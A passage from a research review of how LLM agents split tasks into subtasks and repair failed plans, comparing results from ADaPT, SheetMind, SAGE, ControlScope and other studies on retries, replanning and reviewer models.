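| Several direct attempts, keeping the best | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Several attempts with notes on earlier failures | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
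| Split once at the start | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

ADaPT used about as many model calls as the methods that made several attempts, so this is close to a comparison of splitting and retrying with equal compute. Splitting did clearly better on all three sets. Plain retries helped little or not at all, which suggests that retrying would not have fixed many of this model's failures. The single direct attempt was allowed more steps than usual, which may be why it sometimes did better than several attempts. Splitting everything at the start did much worse than ADaPT, partly because one step that was still too hard could make the whole task fail.

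These results apply more to tasks that are too hard than to faulty splits. ADaPT splits a failed step further but doesn't replace the split above it. It also acts only when the answerer reports a failure, and every answerer may report success even when the split is faulty. Prasad and colleagues found that the model's reports closely matched actual success in their games, where the environment responds to each action. They caution that models often evaluate their own work poorly, and suggest better self-evaluation as a way to extend the method to question answering.

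*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for answering questions about images that asks a subquestion only if the model assigned a low probability to its first answer, because splitting can also spoil right answers. On one question set, where a 3-billion-parameter model was right about half the time, subquestions corrected 7.8 percent of its wrong answers but spoiled 10.9 percent of its right ones, so splitting every question would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Splitting only the third of the questions with the least confident answers raised accuracy by 1.2 points, though the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result.

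They also found that the smallest decomposers wrote many gibberish subquestions, yet these sometimes corrected as many errors as sensible ones. A better result after a split therefore doesn't prove that the split was good, because part of the gain may come just from prompting the model to answer again.

### A manager that splits every spreadsheet task

*SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026 revision) isolated the effect of a decomposer on 221 spreadsheet tasks. In the basic version, one model carried out the whole instruction step by step. In another, a manager model first split the instruction into subtasks, with the same overall limit on steps. Both versions used GPT-5-mini.

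The basic version completed 55.2 percent of the tasks. Adding the manager raised that by 1.4 points, or three tasks, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.68). A gain of five points or more would probably have shown up in a test of this size, so the manager's effect on accuracy was at most modest.

The manager gained 6.2 points on tasks with formulas, which was better than its average, but lost 7.7 points on pivot tables, which the system could already make in a single step. These differences rest on only a few tasks, but they fit the idea behind ADaPT that splitting helps only when the answerer can't do the job directly. SheetMind's manager split every task, so the experiment doesn't test ADaPT's rule.

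The manager did change how the system failed. The share of tasks in which the system reported success but produced a wrong spreadsheet fell from 33 to 25 percent, while failures that the system could detect rose from 12 to 19 percent. This matters when choosing a repair, because the retry calculation works only if someone knows that the result is wrong. A decomposition can therefore be useful without producing more correct answers if it makes more of its failures detectable.

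Visible failures help only if the check that reports them is sound. The researchers also tried a reviewing model that checked after each action whether the whole subtask was finished. It rejected 76 percent of the actions, mostly because later steps had not happened yet, and the system often repeated work that was already correct. When the reviewer instead checked whether the action had achieved its own purpose, it rejected only 4 percent. Without the manager, this version raised accuracy by 4.5 points, a statistically significant gain.

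Splitting can also leave too few steps for each subquestion. In a small pilot reported in *VReAct* (2026), 12 of the 15 runs without a plan gave the right answer, compared with 1 of the 12 runs that followed one. *VReAct* attributes the gap to a limit of twelve steps, which left each of four subtasks only three, just enough to search, read and finish, so the answerer couldn't reword a failed search. The runs came from several versions of the system, so the plans may not be the only reason for the gap. In SheetMind, letting subtasks draw on a shared budget made little difference.

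### Revising a split midway

Many systems can change their plan during a run. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model its plan for a web page task failed. The model has to judge whether the plan can be saved, then write a new one that either starts from scratch or continues from the last successful action. The prompt doesn't let the model keep the plan and repeat the failed step, so the system has to make a new split even when the fault was in an answer.

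*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) suggests that a model required to write out the whole remaining plan may reconsider its strategy, whereas a model choosing only the next action may keep repeating what it just tried. This is a plausible argument for replanning when the strategy is at fault, but otherwise a complete new plan is mostly wasted effort.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated household robots that splits a task into two to five subgoals. When an action fails, the model makes a local repair: it rewrites only the remaining steps of the current subgoal, and keeps the finished work and the later subgoals. In tests where the researchers inserted failures during a run, local repair recovered as often as rewriting the whole remaining plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. Because the researchers inserted the failures, the choice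 of subgoals was not at fault. The result is good evidence for trying a local repair first when the split is sound, but it does not show how well local repair would work when a subgoal is missing.

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing faulty plans because it used programs that a model had written. A second model reviewed each program as it ran. In one condition, the program continued unchanged. In another, the reviewer could edit the inputs to the next tool call. In the third, the reviewer could also replace the rest of the program. The table gives the number of tasks completed, with a range where the researchers ran several comparisons.

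| Tasks and reviewer | No changes | Edit the next call | Edit or replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, slower reasoning reviewer | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks, reasoning reviewer | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in everyday apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

A larger change is sometimes necessary. In one of the file tasks, the program read student records one at a time, but the number of calls was limited. A reviewer could correct the path of the next file or replace the whole loop with one that read the records in batches. On most tasks, however, permission to replace the program made little difference, and with a fast reviewer it sometimes did harm.

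On the 87 household tasks, reviews that could replace the program used 29.7 times as much output text as making no changes, but solved only two more tasks. On the app tasks, every replacement also renewed the program's allowance of calls, so the small gain there may not come from better plans. Editing the next call is closer to rewording one subquestion than to answering a leaf again.

None of these experiments compares a new split with new answers on the same failed runs using equal compute. ADaPT matched the number of calls, but it compared splitting with not splitting. SAGE compared a small revision with a large one where only a small one was needed. The evidence therefore supports first trying the repair that takes less compute, but it doesn't establish how many failed retries should trigger a new split.

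A system that switches to a new plan should also give it time to work. In two failed runs of a file-organising task, Ning and colleagues found that the reviewer had written a replacement that could have succeeded, but a later review interrupted it. In other runs, however, a later review completed an incomplete repair. Preventing reviews of the program for five calls at a time reduced the amount of text the models wrote by 19.4 percent, but led to one fewer success in 20 runs.
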